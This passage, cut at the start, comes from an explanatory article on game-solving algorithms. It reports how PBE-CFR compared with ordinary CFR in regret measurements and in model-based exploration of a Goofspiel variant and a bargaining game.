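| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
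| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

The remaining gains are about a thousandth of a typical payoff. The theoretical limit is far looser, at about 1.8 after 500 iterations with a payoff range of 10 and four actions. PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR, but the times were of the same order of magnitude.

Regret falls slowly, however. A quantity proportional to 1/√T would drop by about 68% as T rises from 500 to 5,000, but these averages drop by only 30% and 15%, mostly in the first 1,000 iterations. The regret may therefore level off above zero in such games. Konicki and colleagues compared only the speed of the two algorithms, so we can't tell how much lower the regret is than CFR's would have been. Their measure also covers only changes to a single action, so it would miss a profitable change that requires two.

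### Using the equilibria to explore a larger game

The simplified games came from a procedure for studying games that are too large to write down but that a computer can simulate. The procedure starts with a model containing only a few strategies. It solves the model, trains a neural network for each player to find a good response to the solution, adds the responses to the model, and repeats. The choice of solution determines what the networks learn to respond to.

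Konicki and colleagues compared PBE-CFR with ordinary CFR in this role, running each for 500 iterations whenever the program had to solve a model. Whichever algorithm had guided the exploration, they judged a model by computing one of its Nash equilibria with CFR and measuring how much players could gain by deviating from it in the full game.

One test used a Goofspiel variant in which both players see the random event but player 2 doesn't see player 1's current action. Averaged over five trials, the results showed that PBE-CFR mostly led to better models than CFR.

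The other test was a bargaining game in which two players divide a set of items. Each has private values for the items and a private outside offer to fall back on. When making a proposal, a player can also reveal whether their outside offer is high or low. Neither CFR nor PBE-CFR was clearly better over 25 trials. CFR did slightly better when the program expanded the model at up to four information sets at a time, and PBE-CFR did slightly better when the limit was eight.

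Konicki and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much the players have to guess. In the Goofspiel variant, player 2 never sees player 1's current action, so adding actions to the model creates more information sets with several histories, where beliefs matter. In the bargaining models, the main hidden fact is whether the opponent's outside offer is high or low, and the opponent can reveal it, so large parts of these models consist of information sets with a single history.

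This explanation is plausible but incomplete. At an information set with one history, the player has nothing to guess, but a Nash equilibrium can still include an empty threat there, which PBE-CFR is designed to remove. In the group's earlier experiments, removing such threats with subgame perfection sped up exploration in several kinds of game. Konicki and colleagues base their explanation on how the models grew and did not test it separately, for example by varying how much the bargainers can hide.
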